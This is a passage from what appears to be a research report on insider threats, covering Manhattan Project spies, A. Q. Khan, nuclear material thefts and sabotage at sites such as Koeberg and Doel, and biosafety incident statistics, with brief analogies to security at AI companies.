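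Most of the leaks were careless talk, and some apparent leaks were harmless. When several Southern clergymen preached about the energy in uranium-235, agents traced the sermons to a Bible college pamphlet. Investigators confirmed no sabotage by enemy agents. However, the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes one apparent case of insider sabotage, in which someone drove nails through the covering of vital power cables at Oak Ridge. Investigators never identified the culprit but thought disgruntled employees were responsible.

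These figures are a poor measure of how much spying took place, because they include innocent suspects and leave out spies whom nobody suspected. The official history expressed confidence that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this was wrong.

Security officers caught no spies at Los Alamos, but they did catch some elsewhere in the Manhattan Project. By early 1943 they knew that people at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, were passing information to the Soviets through local communists, and the laboratory dismissed those it identified. In 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet agent's contacts with laboratory staff in Chicago. In both places, investigators found the insiders by following Soviet officials and Communist Party members. The National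 Counterintelligence Center dates the discovery of the Los Alamos spying to the late summer of 1945, but the individual cases don't support a date that early.

| Insider | Work | Began at the site | Investigators learned of the spying | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Senior theorist, Los Alamos | 1944 | 1949 | 1950 |
| Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | 1944 | 1950 | 1950 |
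| Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | 1944 | About 1950 | 1995 |
| Koval | Radiation monitor, Oak Ridge and Dayton | 1944 | 1954 or soon after | 2007 |
| Seborer | Army technician, Los Alamos | 1944 | 1955 | 2019 |

Investigators identified these five only after the war, when the Soviet Union had tested a bomb or was about to. The evidence came from decoded messages, a captured courier, an informant and an investigation of somebody else. None of the five was identified because a supervisor or coworker noticed something wrong at work.

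The people who reviewed Seborer for security never suspected him of espionage, although his communist associations were known. In 1949 his commanding officer at a Navy sonar laboratory wanted him removed as a security risk because of those associations. A review board overturned the decision, and the laboratory later agreed to keep him. He moved to another Navy office, failed to get a clearance there, resigned, and sailed for Europe in July 1951.

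Even after the FBI learned what Seborer had done, it had reasons to keep quiet. He was already behind the Iron Curtain, and a vigorous investigation might have exposed the informant, who was one of the bureau's best sources on the Communist Party. An internal memo also reassured senior officials that the FBI was "not vulnerable" to blame for the delay. The public record of insider cases therefore lags behind what governments know, which lags behind what happened, so the known cases give only a minimum rate of spies per person-year, especially for recent decades.

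The project's leaders had knowingly accepted some of this risk. Groves cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos despite his past communist associations and a security officer's doubts, because he thought Oppenheimer was essential to the project. Groves later recalled that in clearance decisions "speed of accomplishment was paramount". No good evidence has emerged that clearing Oppenheimer harmed security, but the same urgency made it easier for others to get in.

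Groves also relied on compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for the job. Scientists hated it, and the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that it had delayed the bomb by 18 months. At Los Alamos the scientific staff had broader access than the technicians, so the policy restricted Seborer and Greenglass far more than it restricted Fuchs, who did the most damage. An AI company that lets its senior researchers see everything so that they can work faster is likewise accepting weaker protection against the insiders who could do the most damage.

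### How much time the spying saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, 1950). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway thinks stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years.

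The Soviet test came earlier than most Americans had expected, but the spies may not account for the difference. In 1946 the CIA had predicted a Soviet bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* cites another 1946 forecast of about 1951, and quotes the physicist Arthur Compton as saying in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. These forecasts were guesses about a secret program, and they could have been wrong because Americans underestimated Soviet scientists.

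The Soviets disagreed about the spies' importance. In the 1990s some former intelligence officers claimed that espionage was responsible for the success of the Soviet bomb project. The scientists were furious and published secret records to show what they had done themselves. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid mistaken approaches, but it had left them many problems to solve. Both groups were defending their reputations. Still, Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior scientists, wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

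Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time espionage saved the Soviets, because they didn't fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work independently. He also points out that most of the effort in building a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. The spies supplied some information about production, but the Soviets had to work out most of it themselves.

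The Soviets were also short of uranium. According to the New York Review of Books, they could not have obtained enough during the war for a reactor like the one Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) cites Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet program, for an estimate that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. If a shortage of plutonium held up the first bomb, getting a design early would have saved less time than it seems, since the design would have had to wait for the material.

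The espionage probably saved the Soviet Union about a year, though the true figure could be much lower or higher. A year is short compared with a nuclear standoff that lasted four decades. The saving depended heavily on one man's access, and it was possible only because the Soviet Union already had the scientists and industry to use what he sent.

### Conviction, family and money

None of the five spied mainly for money. Fuchs and Hall volunteered because of their beliefs. Greenglass and Seborer shared those beliefs but were drawn in through their families, and Koval was following orders from an intelligence service he had already joined. Greenglass accepted $500 from Gold, as both men testified at the Rosenberg trial, but there is little sign that he would have refused to spy without it. The historian John Earl Haynes told Smithsonian Magazine that some of the atomic spies were committed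 communists, while others thought the world would be safer if no country had a monopoly on the bomb.

*A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper by Camp and Williams, compares ten espionage cases from 1941 to 2001, most of them involving intelligence agencies or the military. Seven of the ten spies were motivated by money. Most made the first approach themselves, sometimes after a personal crisis such as a divorce, and seven stole only information they came across in their normal duties. Counterintelligence specialists helped choose the cases to provide a variety of lessons, so the figures don't show how common each motive is among spies.

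Spies in both groups tended to volunteer, so an employer that watches only for foreign recruiters will miss those who approach a foreign government themselves. Checks on debt and unexplained wealth could have caught some of the later spies but would have been nearly useless against Fuchs or Hall. Screening for political beliefs might have worked better in 1944, but it would also have excluded Oppenheimer and many others who never betrayed anyone.

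### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had no post at a weapons laboratory and no high clearance. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a contractor for the Dutch part of Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up Urenco to enrich uranium for power stations. Enrichment plants use fast-spinning machines called centrifuges, which can also produce material for bombs.

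The firm treated Khan's access as limited, but in practice it grew. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in late 1974 his employer lent him to the plant for just over two weeks to help translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. By then he had written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help build a bomb. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan wanted Pakistan to match it. Like Fuchs, he volunteered out of conviction, in his case national loyalty rather than communism.

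A coworker, Frits Veerman, became suspicious of Khan and reported him. In 1975 the firm moved Khan away from sensitive work, and that December he left for a holiday in Pakistan and never came back. He took knowledge of centrifuge designs and of the companies that supplied the parts, which was nearly as useful. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could keep watching him. If Lubbers is right, the authorities noticed Khan in time and chose not to stop him.

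The affair became public in 1979. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeals court threw out the verdict two years later because he had not been properly summoned. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 2004 Khan admitted on television that he had passed nuclear technology to other countries. His network's customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea.

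Khan probably did more lasting damage than any of the Los Alamos spies, although his employer was a commercial contractor and the technology was meant for civilian power. His official level of access was a poor guide to the harm he could do, since a short translation job was enough for his purposes.

### Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni

Mascheroni, a naturalized American citizen born in Argentina, worked as a physicist at Los Alamos from 1979 until he lost his job in 1988. He believed the government had wrongly rejected his proposal for producing fusion energy with a particular kind of laser, and he spent years lobbying Congress over this grievance. His wife, Marjorie, kept working at the laboratory as a technical writer.

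In 2008 an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan government official contacted Mascheroni. Mascheroni told the agent he could help Venezuela build a nuclear weapon within ten years, and he delivered a 132-page document describing a weapons program. He told reporters in 2009 he had offered only unclassified material available on the internet. But in 2013 he pleaded guilty to passing on restricted nuclear weapons data, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. His wife received a year and a day for her part.

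No foreign government gained anything from Mascheroni. Prosecutors did not accuse Venezuela of seeking the information, and the supposed Venezuelan official he dealt with was an FBI agent from the start. The sting showed that he was willing to sell nuclear secrets, but not whether he would have found a real buyer. In a count of harmful events, his case is an attempt that the government arranged and controlled.

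The Mascheroni case is still a useful warning about former staff. By 2008 he had been gone from Los Alamos for twenty years, far longer than any routine monitoring of a departing employee would last. He had complained to politicians for years, so his resentment was no secret. But many scientists are bitter about a rejected project, and the FBI's failed espionage investigation of Wen Ho Lee, another Los Alamos scientist, had already shown the danger of acting on suspicion without enough evidence.

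### The Winnipeg scientists

The closest biological counterpart to these cases is Canadian and much less settled. Xiangguo Qiu, who had helped develop a treatment for Ebola, led work on vaccines and antivirals at the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, the country's only public laboratory at the highest level of containment. Her husband, Keding Cheng, was a biologist there. Officials escorted both out of the building in July 2019, and the Public Health Agency of Canada fired them in January 2021.

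The government resisted explaining why for years and went to court to avoid giving Parliament the records. In February 2024 it released hundreds of pages. They describe ties to Chinese institutions that Qiu had not disclosed, including a Chinese patent that named her as an inventor and applications to programs that recruit scientists working abroad. They also describe breaches of security rules, such as Cheng's failure to supervise visitors adequately.

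Canada's intelligence service went further, concluding that Qiu had deliberately shared scientific information with Chinese institutions and had repeatedly lied to investigators about it. She denied wrongdoing. When the records came out, the police were still investigating and had charged neither scientist.

In March 2019, Qiu helped arrange a shipment of Ebola and Henipah viruses from Winnipeg to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Journalists often connect this shipment with the dismissals. Managers at the laboratory knew about it and had approved it. Whether they should have is a fair question about their judgment, but it is separate from whether an employee stole something.

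Hiding a foreign affiliation is serious misconduct in a laboratory that handles Ebola, because it stops the employer from judging a conflict of loyalty, but it does not prove spying. Scientists sometimes conceal outside posts to collect a second salary or avoid paperwork. In biology, it can also be hard to tell improper disclosure from ordinary collaboration, since researchers are expected to share results and samples. The intelligence service's conclusion deserves weight, but it was reached partly in secret and has not been tested at trial. The evidence released in 2024 supports counting the Winnipeg case among undisclosed foreign ties and security breaches, but not among proven cases of espionage.

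## Theft and sabotage by workers at nuclear sites

The spies mostly took information. Workers at nuclear sites have also stolen uranium and sabotaged equipment, usually for reasons unrelated to a foreign government.

### Thefts that nobody noticed

Bunn and Sagan attribute all known nuclear thefts to insiders. For the unexplained thefts, in which someone took material in bulk form, such as powder, they infer this by elimination. An outsider would have had to get in, find the material and leave unnoticed, while an employee who handled it every day was already inside and knew what the inventory would show.

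*Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (Bunn, 2017) reports that nearly all the stolen weapons-usable material that authorities have seized seems to have come from plants that process it in bulk, where small amounts are easier to remove. It also reports that in every known theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the thief had finished before any armed guards responded.

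The inference is stronger for a well-guarded plant than for a neglected one, where an outsider might also come and go unseen. Officials have sometimes been more cautious, as when the National Nuclear Security Administration wrote "almost all" in its fact sheet *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012).

### Leonid Smirnov

The best-documented theft took place at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, which researched reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer there, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90 percent. Potter and Sokova (2002) describe it as the first theft in the former Soviet Union that was significant for the spread of nuclear weapons.

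In a 1996 interview, which Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov* presents under the wrong first name, Smirnov said he had lived from paycheck to paycheck, and that in 1992 prices began to rise much faster than his salary. Then he read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and decided to do the same. He wanted money for a new refrigerator and a gas stove. He hoped to get $500 at most, which was two years' pay, and he had no buyer.

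Smirnov's job included weighing the uranium and accounting for it. Processing always loses some material, so the institute accepted losses of about 3 percent as irretrievable. According to Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, he could take about 1 percent a month without exceeding that allowance. If he took the full 1 percent, roughly 44 kilograms passed through the laboratory each month, and the institute was prepared to write off about 1.3 kilograms a month, nearly as much as he stole in total. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, notes that the IAEA recommends basing limits on accepted losses on how much material a weapon requires. She also thinks a two-person rule might have prevented the theft, since Smirnov worked with the uranium alone.

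Luch never noticed anything missing. Smirnov stopped stealing after about three and a half months because he had passed his target and was growing nervous. He set off for Moscow to leave the uranium in a station locker, and greeted some neighbors on the platform in Podolsk. The police suspected the neighbors of stealing batteries from a factory and arrested the whole group. Smirnov told the officers what was in his bag because he was afraid they would open the containers and spill the uranium. A judge gave him three years' probation.

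Smirnov's theft might not have been counted if his neighbors hadn't stolen batteries. An article on the Frontline website, drawing on a review by Russian prosecutors, mentions about ten criminal cases of nuclear theft in four years, including his. That number doesn't show how many thieves were never caught.

Two American thefts were discovered much faster. In 1979 David Learned Dale, a temporary contractor at a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, stole two cans of low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. The company learned of the theft from his letter demanding $100,000 for their return, and the FBI arrested him within days. He was sentenced to 15 years, far more than Smirnov got for stealing weapons-grade material. In 2009 Alex Maestas, a technician at Los Alamos, took about $2,000 worth of gold contaminated with plutonium,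 apparently for the gold. A radiation monitor detected it as he was leaving his work area.

### The Koeberg bombing

Bunn and Sagan call the 1982 bombing of the Koeberg nuclear power station, near Cape Town, the most spectacular known case of nuclear sabotage by an insider. The bomber, Rodney Wilkinson, opposed both apartheid and nuclear power, but took a job as a draftsman for one of the contractors building the plant because he needed the money. He took a copy of the plans to Zimbabwe, where he and his girlfriend, Heather Gray, gave it to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting white minority rule. The ANC asked him to go back and attack the plant himself.

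Four bombs exploded at Koeberg on December 18 and 19, 1982. Two were on the reactor heads, the steel lids of the vessels that would later hold the fuel. According to van Wyk (2015), in *Nuclear terrorism in Africa*, estimates at the time put the damage at 450 to 500 million rand. Officials first expected a delay of up to ten months, but later reports put it at 18 months. Hobbs and Moran give a figure of $50 million for the damage, which looks too low because a rand was worth nearly a dollar in 1982. The Center for Public Integrity's figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars", in *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero*, is more plausible.

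Wilkinson told Carrim, in *Rodney Wilkinson*, that nobody had vetted him for either of his jobs at the site. A basic check would have revealed that he had deserted from the army. The minister responsible for energy said that watertight security was very difficult with about 5,000 people working on the construction site. Paul Semark, a senior executive at Koeberg, later claimed that managers had expected the ANC to attack before the fuel arrived and had identified December 16 as the likely date. The Mail & Guardian called this claim extraordinary. If it is true, managers predicted the date of the explosions to within two days but failed to identify the employee who was planning them.

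The public learned Wilkinson's name only when Beresford (1995) told the couple's story, 13 years after the bombing. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission granted both amnesty in 1999.

### The Doel 4 turbine

On August 5, 2014, someone opened a valve at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor near Antwerp, and drained the oil that lubricated its steam turbine. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* puts the loss at 65,000 liters in 37 minutes. The plant shut down automatically, but too late to prevent damage to the turbine, and the plant stayed offline until the end of the year.

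An early estimate put the repairs at €30 million. Ten years later, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that repairs and lost production had together cost nearly €140 million. The true figure may be higher. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that the operator, Electrabel, could lose €40 million a month while the plant was down, which would come to almost €200 million over the whole outage, excluding repairs.

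Electrabel said that no outsiders had entered the plant. Belgian regulators thought a worker had probably done it deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). Federal prosecutors took over the case and looked into terrorism, but had too many possible suspects. Access cards at the plant weren't closely matched to people's jobs, and that part of the site had too few cameras. In the anthrax investigation, by contrast, the FBI could at least use entry records to work out who had been in the rooms and when. More than five years after the sabotage, prosecutors released a composite portrait of a suspect, according to The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*. The authorities closed the file in 2022 without establishing who did it or why.

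Alex Polfliet, an energy expert, argued in a 2024 book that investigators had neglected signs of terrorism. He pointed to two attempts to sabotage pumps at Doel in the preceding weeks, and to two workers who had left in 2012 to join Islamic State in Syria. The plant also dismissed people over security concerns in the months after the incident, reportedly about 60. None of this connects a terrorist to the valve, and nobody claimed responsibility.

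Bunn thinks the person responsible may have been a disgruntled employee, perhaps one involved in a labor dispute, and notes that this kind of damage could not have released radiation. A grievance seems a more likely motive than terrorism, but that is also a guess, since nobody has identified the person.

### San Onofre

The 2012 incident at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, may not have been sabotage. In late October the operator, Southern California Edison, found engine coolant in the oil system of a backup diesel generator. Both reactors were already shut down, so there was no immediate danger. But a plant relies on these generators when it loses outside power, and this one would have failed.

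Edison told regulators that an internal investigation had found evidence of potential tampering with a generator at the San Onofre nuclear plant. A spokeswoman said the evidence was "not conclusive", according to the Associated Press article *Possible generator tampering found at nuke plant* (2012). The plant had recently laid off hundreds of workers. In HuffPost's *San Onofre Nuclear Plant Investigating Possible Sabotage Of Safety System*, David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that disgruntled workers at other American plants had cut wires and glued doors shut, but that this history did not prove anyone had tampered with the generator. Bunn and Sagan describe the incident as apparent insider sabotage, and it should be treated as suspected rather than proven.

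### What the saboteurs wanted

None of these people is known to have tried to release radiation. Wilkinson told Daily Maverick that the bombing had to be a political statement and that he had to carry it out safely, before the plant started up. He also admitted to Carrim that decades of retelling may have altered what he remembers. But the timing supports his account, since the reactors held no fuel and he set the bombs to go off on a weekend, when few people would be there. The fuel stored elsewhere on the site was beyond the reach of the bombs.

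Other motives were pettier. Bunn mentions Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the computers of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania to draw attention to its poor security and be rewarded for his diligence. Minor damage may be more common than the famous cases suggest. Bunn and Sagan cite a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980, most of them attributed to insiders.

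How reassuring this is depends on why nothing worse happened. Perhaps almost nobody who works at a nuclear plant wants to cause a disaster. Or perhaps a few people wanted to, but couldn't get hired, couldn't reach the right equipment, or gave up because a reactor has several independent safety systems and a heavy containment building. People stopped in these ways would rarely appear in a list of incidents, so we can't tell from the list which explanation is right.

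Koeberg is some evidence for the first explanation, because the plant's security failed completely and Wilkinson still chose to limit the harm. He could have tried to keep his job until the reactors were running. Ilyass Boughalab is another example. He checked welds for a contractor at Doel and had clearance to enter areas where sabotage could have caused a major release. He left to fight for Islamic State almost two years before the turbine was damaged. Bunn reports that he had nothing to do with that damage and, as far as anyone knows, never acted against the reactor. But these are only two people, and another insider might choose differently.

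Sabotage can also do more harm than the saboteur intended. If someone did sabotage the San Onofre generator, it may have been only to get back at managers over the layoffs. But if the power had then failed while a reactor was running, the same act could have contributed to a serious accident.

The public record is also thin. Scott Sagan, quoted by Parker (2014) in *Researcher finds greatest dangers to nuclear facilities are sabotage and theft*, said that good unclassified information about such incidents is usually lacking and warned that relative success can breed complacency. Camp and Williams, in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, add that sites may keep incidents quiet to avoid embarrassment. A cut wire is easier to hide than a bombed reactor or a five-month outage.

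### Power plants and fuel institutes

Only Maestas worked at a weapons laboratory. Koeberg, Doel and San Onofre were power plants, Luch was a research institute, and Wilmington made reactor fuel.

These cases should not be combined with the record of Los Alamos or Livermore, because the workforces were different. Koeberg was a construction site that hired thousands of people and, by Wilkinson's account, checked none of the contractors' staff. Wages at Luch had collapsed along with the Soviet economy. American weapons scientists need security clearances and have had steadier pay, so theft and sabotage are probably rarer among them. Like many of the power plants, AI companies are commercial businesses that lose money whenever security slows the work down.

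However, a power reactor is a poor stand-in for a dangerous AI model. Sabotaging a reactor usually costs its owner a great deal of money but hurts nobody else, because many other things have to go wrong before radiation escapes. Those protections no longer apply to stolen uranium, bacteria or model weights, so what happens next depends on who ends up with them. Smirnov only wanted money for a refrigerator, but he told his interviewer that if he had sold the uranium, he wouldn't have cared what the buyers did with it.

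## Careless and rule-breaking laboratory staff

Laboratory staff who mean no harm cause dangerous incidents far more often than spies, thieves and saboteurs do. Some break rules to save time, and others make mistakes. Sometimes staff follow a procedure exactly, but the procedure doesn't work, and the institution is at fault.

### What counts as a release, a loss or a theft

American laboratories must immediately tell the Federal Select Agent Program about any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A theft is an unauthorized taking, and a loss is a failure to account for material. Releases include worker exposures as well as escapes, so needle sticks, bites from infected animals and spills outside a safety cabinet (the ventilated box in which staff handle dangerous samples) all count.

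| Year | Releases reported | Losses reported | Thefts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 273 | 9 | 0 |
| 2023 | 215 | 8 | 0 |
| 2022 | 170 | 6 | 0 |
| 2021 | 177 | 8 | 0 |

Official reports to Congress, which the conservative group Judicial Watch has published, give similar figures for earlier years: 219 releases and 13 losses in 2019, 193 releases and eight losses in 2018, and no thefts in either year.

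Only one of the 658 releases reported from 2022 to 2024 led to illness. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, a worker fell ill in 2023 after being cut while dissecting an infected animal in the wild, and recovered fully. Of the 273 releases in 2024, the program agreed that 42 posed little or no risk to workers. The other 231 exposed someone, and in nearly all of those cases the laboratory arranged medical checks or preventive treatment, for 945 people in total.

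Most of the people involved didn't work in biodefense. Laboratories that aren't registered to keep select agents reported 190 of the 2024 releases and treated or monitored 876 of the 945 people. Many of these are hospital or diagnostic laboratories, where a technician may open a patient's sample without knowing what is in it. Registered laboratories reported 87 releases in 2023 and 83 in 2024, so the whole increase in the total came from unregistered ones and isn't a sign that biodefense staff are getting more careless.

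The reports also give little indication of how many workers knowingly broke a rule. In 2018, 138 of the 193 releases happened when someone handled an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Another 22 involved failures of protective gear, ten were needle sticks or similar exposures, and four were escaped animals. The 138 would include both a worker who recklessly skipped the cabinet because it was slow and one who had no reason to suspect the sample was dangerous.

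Most reported losses are record-keeping errors. Eight of the nine reported in 2024 were of this kind, such as a sample that someone had used up or destroyed without updating the inventory, and the laboratory recovered the ninth. The Federal Select Agent Program's summary for 2023 also attributes all eight of that year's losses to record keeping. The program shared 16 security matters with the FBI in 2023, seven of which were considered for criminal investigation. In 2022 it shared 24, and it reported that the FBI considered none of them for criminal investigation.

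The zeros in the theft column don't rule out thefts, because a laboratory can report only a theft it has noticed. A thief could take a trace of bacteria and leave the vial in place, and the Sandia team thought Fort Detrick was unlikely to notice a theft that small. There are also doubts about the regulator, because a Government Accountability Office investigation, as reported by The Scientist, found that the program lacked independent oversight.

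### Mistakes that belong to the institution

In June 2014, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories on its Atlanta campus. Staff believed they had killed the bacteria, but later noticed growth on culture plates left in an incubator about a week longer than planned. As many as 84 employees may have come into contact with live anthrax. None fell ill, and the CDC later judged it very unlikely that anyone had been exposed.

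The scientist who prepared the samples made an error, but the CDC's own review attributed the incident mainly to the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff, who could have caught the problem before the work began. The CDC also helps run the Federal Select Agent Program, so it failed at a task it regulates in other laboratories.

A few weeks later, workers clearing out a cold storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland, found boxes of old vials. Six contained smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s, and tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eradicated it, and by international agreement only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, may keep the virus. The failure was that nobody had been responsible for checking the room in all those years. No insider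 seems to have been reckless, since whoever stored the vials probably broke no rule at the time, and the people who worked near them decades later didn't know they were there.

The largest of these incidents came to light in May 2015, when a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah. The Defense Department found that Dugway had been sending out live spores for more than a decade, and that suspect samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories, some abroad. Of 33 batches in Dugway's stocks, 17 contained live spores. One careless technician could not plausibly explain so many failures. The method for killing the spores was unreliable, and the test afterwards was too weak to show it.

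An Army investigation still recommended holding 12 people accountable, including a former commander of the site. A manager who ignores signs that a procedure is failing can be reckless even if all the laboratory staff follow the rules.

In February 2009, about six months after Ivins's death, his old laboratory, USAMRIID, suspended most of its work with select agents because it had found vials that weren't in its database. A full inventory took about four months and found more than 9,200 unrecorded vials in a collection of about 70,000, or roughly one in eight. Many had belonged to scientists who had left. Unrecorded vials are less alarming than missing ones, but if someone had stolen one, the laboratory's records would not have shown it.

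Ten years later the CDC halted research at the same institute over safety lapses, Williams reports in *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*. A spokesperson said that no pathogens had been found outside authorized areas. Regulators treat failures like this as institutional and act against the whole laboratory. In 2021 two organizations had their registrations fully suspended, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and in 2023 one lost its registration.

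### Thomas Butler and the plague samples

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a respected plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock, fearing terrorism. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it and said the agents had pressed him into signing it. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

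Investigators then examined how Butler had moved his samples. He had collected plague bacteria from patients in Tanzania, carried them to the United States on passenger flights, and taken some to government laboratories without the required permits. Prosecutors charged him with 69 counts. Some concerned the samples and his statements to the FBI, but most were for allegedly cheating the university out of money from drug company contracts.

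In December 2003 a jury convicted him on 47 counts and acquitted him on 22. It cleared him of smuggling the bacteria into the country and of lying to the FBI about the vials. Only three of the convictions involved plague, all for one package he had sent back to Tanzania without an export license or proper labeling, and the other 44 were about money. He was sentenced to two years in prison and lost his career.

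Many scientists thought the prosecution was far out of proportion. Several Nobel laureates defended the accused researcher, and the presidents of two of the national academies wrote to the attorney general with concerns. Researchers had carried samples by hand for decades, and his supporters argued that universities normally settle contract disputes themselves. They also warned that the case would drive people out of plague research. The government could answer that the anthrax letters had changed what the public was entitled to expect, and that a plague expert had no excuse for ignoring the rules on shipping it.

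Butler's package to Tanzania was a real but small violation, so both sides have a point about it. The jury's verdict favors his defenders on the more frightening accusations. Prosecutors probably wouldn't have examined his contracts so closely if he hadn't first reported the vials missing. Other scientists may have concluded that reporting a problem is dangerous, and the count of losses depends on their willingness to report them. In a count of insider cases, Butler belongs among the people who broke transport rules, since his financial convictions have no bearing on biosecurity.

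In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, prosecutors charged Vincent Munster and Claude Kwe, two scientists from an NIH laboratory in Montana, with smuggling vials of deactivated mpox virus from Africa and lying about it to investigators at an airport in Michigan. The FBI tested 20 of the vials. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), 17 contained deactivated virus, one contained chickenpox virus, and two contained only human DNA.

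The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, says that documents going back at least a decade show a pattern of treating the rules for moving pathogens as negotiable. KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* reports the opposite view, quoting colleagues who call Munster's work on the origins of dangerous viruses indispensable. The charges are unproven, and deactivated virus can't infect anyone. But if the charges are true, the two men, like Butler, were experts who trusted their own judgment of the danger more than the paperwork. Better safety training would do little to prevent this, because such people already understand the hazard better than their trainers would.

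### The Los Alamos files

The best-known nuclear example of this kind is from Los Alamos. In October 2006, police answering a call at a mobile home near the laboratory found computer drives and papers containing more than 1,000 pages of classified information. The material belonged to a woman who had worked for a contractor, scanning old weapons documents into an electronic archive. She said she had taken it home to catch up on her work, and investigators found no evidence that she had given it to anyone.

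She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation. The Department of Energy also blamed the institution and proposed fines totaling $3.3 million against the University of California, which had run the laboratory until that June, and the company that replaced it. Blaming both her and the laboratory seems fair. She knew that classified documents had to stay at work, but the laboratory had made it too easy to take them out and failed to notice they were gone.

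A foreign intelligence service would have valued those drives as much as anything a spy could deliver, and a burglar could have taken them while they were in the mobile home. An AI company employee would be taking a similar risk for a similar reason by copying research code to a personal laptop to finish a job over the weekend, or by using a model outside the company's monitoring because the approved route is slow.

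### The damaged suit at Fort Detrick

A recent case is harder to classify. On April 29, 2025, the health department ordered the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick to stop its research. The facility, which belongs to the NIH and is separate from USAMRIID, studies Ebola and other deadly viruses. According to Gizmodo, it houses one of about a dozen North American laboratories allowed to handle pathogens at the highest level of containment.

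The reported reason was an incident that March. A health department official told Fox News that a contractor had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel, according to The Blaze's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute*. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, also described it as an act of revenge in a personal dispute. The contractor was fired. Fox News reported another incident the previous November, and said the facility's director was put on leave for being slow to report the damaged equipment.

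If this account is right, the contractor meant to harm one person and was reckless about everyone else's safety. Nothing suggests the contractor wanted to start an outbreak, but an infected colleague could have carried a virus out of the building, and anyone who worked there would have known that. The case meets the definition of a malicious insider because the contractor used authorized access to put someone in danger, even though the contractor probably never considered the worst possible outcome.

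There is little public evidence, and most of it comes from officials who had a decision to defend. Closing a facility with 168 staff is a drastic response to the conduct of one person who had already been fired. Three members of Congress were still asking in a letter a year later what the FBI had found and when the halt had ended (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026).

### How many careless acts for each malicious one

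The six years of figures above contain 1,247 reported releases and no reported thefts. A count of zero can't be turned directly into a ratio, but a standard rule of thumb is that if an event didn't happen during some period, the true average for a period of that length is probably no more than three. This gives at least 400 releases for every theft. Registered laboratories alone, whose staff are the relevant insiders, had 170 releases in 2023 and 2024, which supports a ratio of at least 50 to one. The second ratio is lower mainly because it rests on less data.

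Both figures depend on laboratories noticing thefts, and theft is only one kind of malicious act. The program has no category for sabotage, so a deliberately cut suit would presumably be counted as a release, like an accidental tear. The larger number may therefore include a few malicious acts, but it would take a great many to change the conclusion that mistakes and carelessness are much more common than malice.

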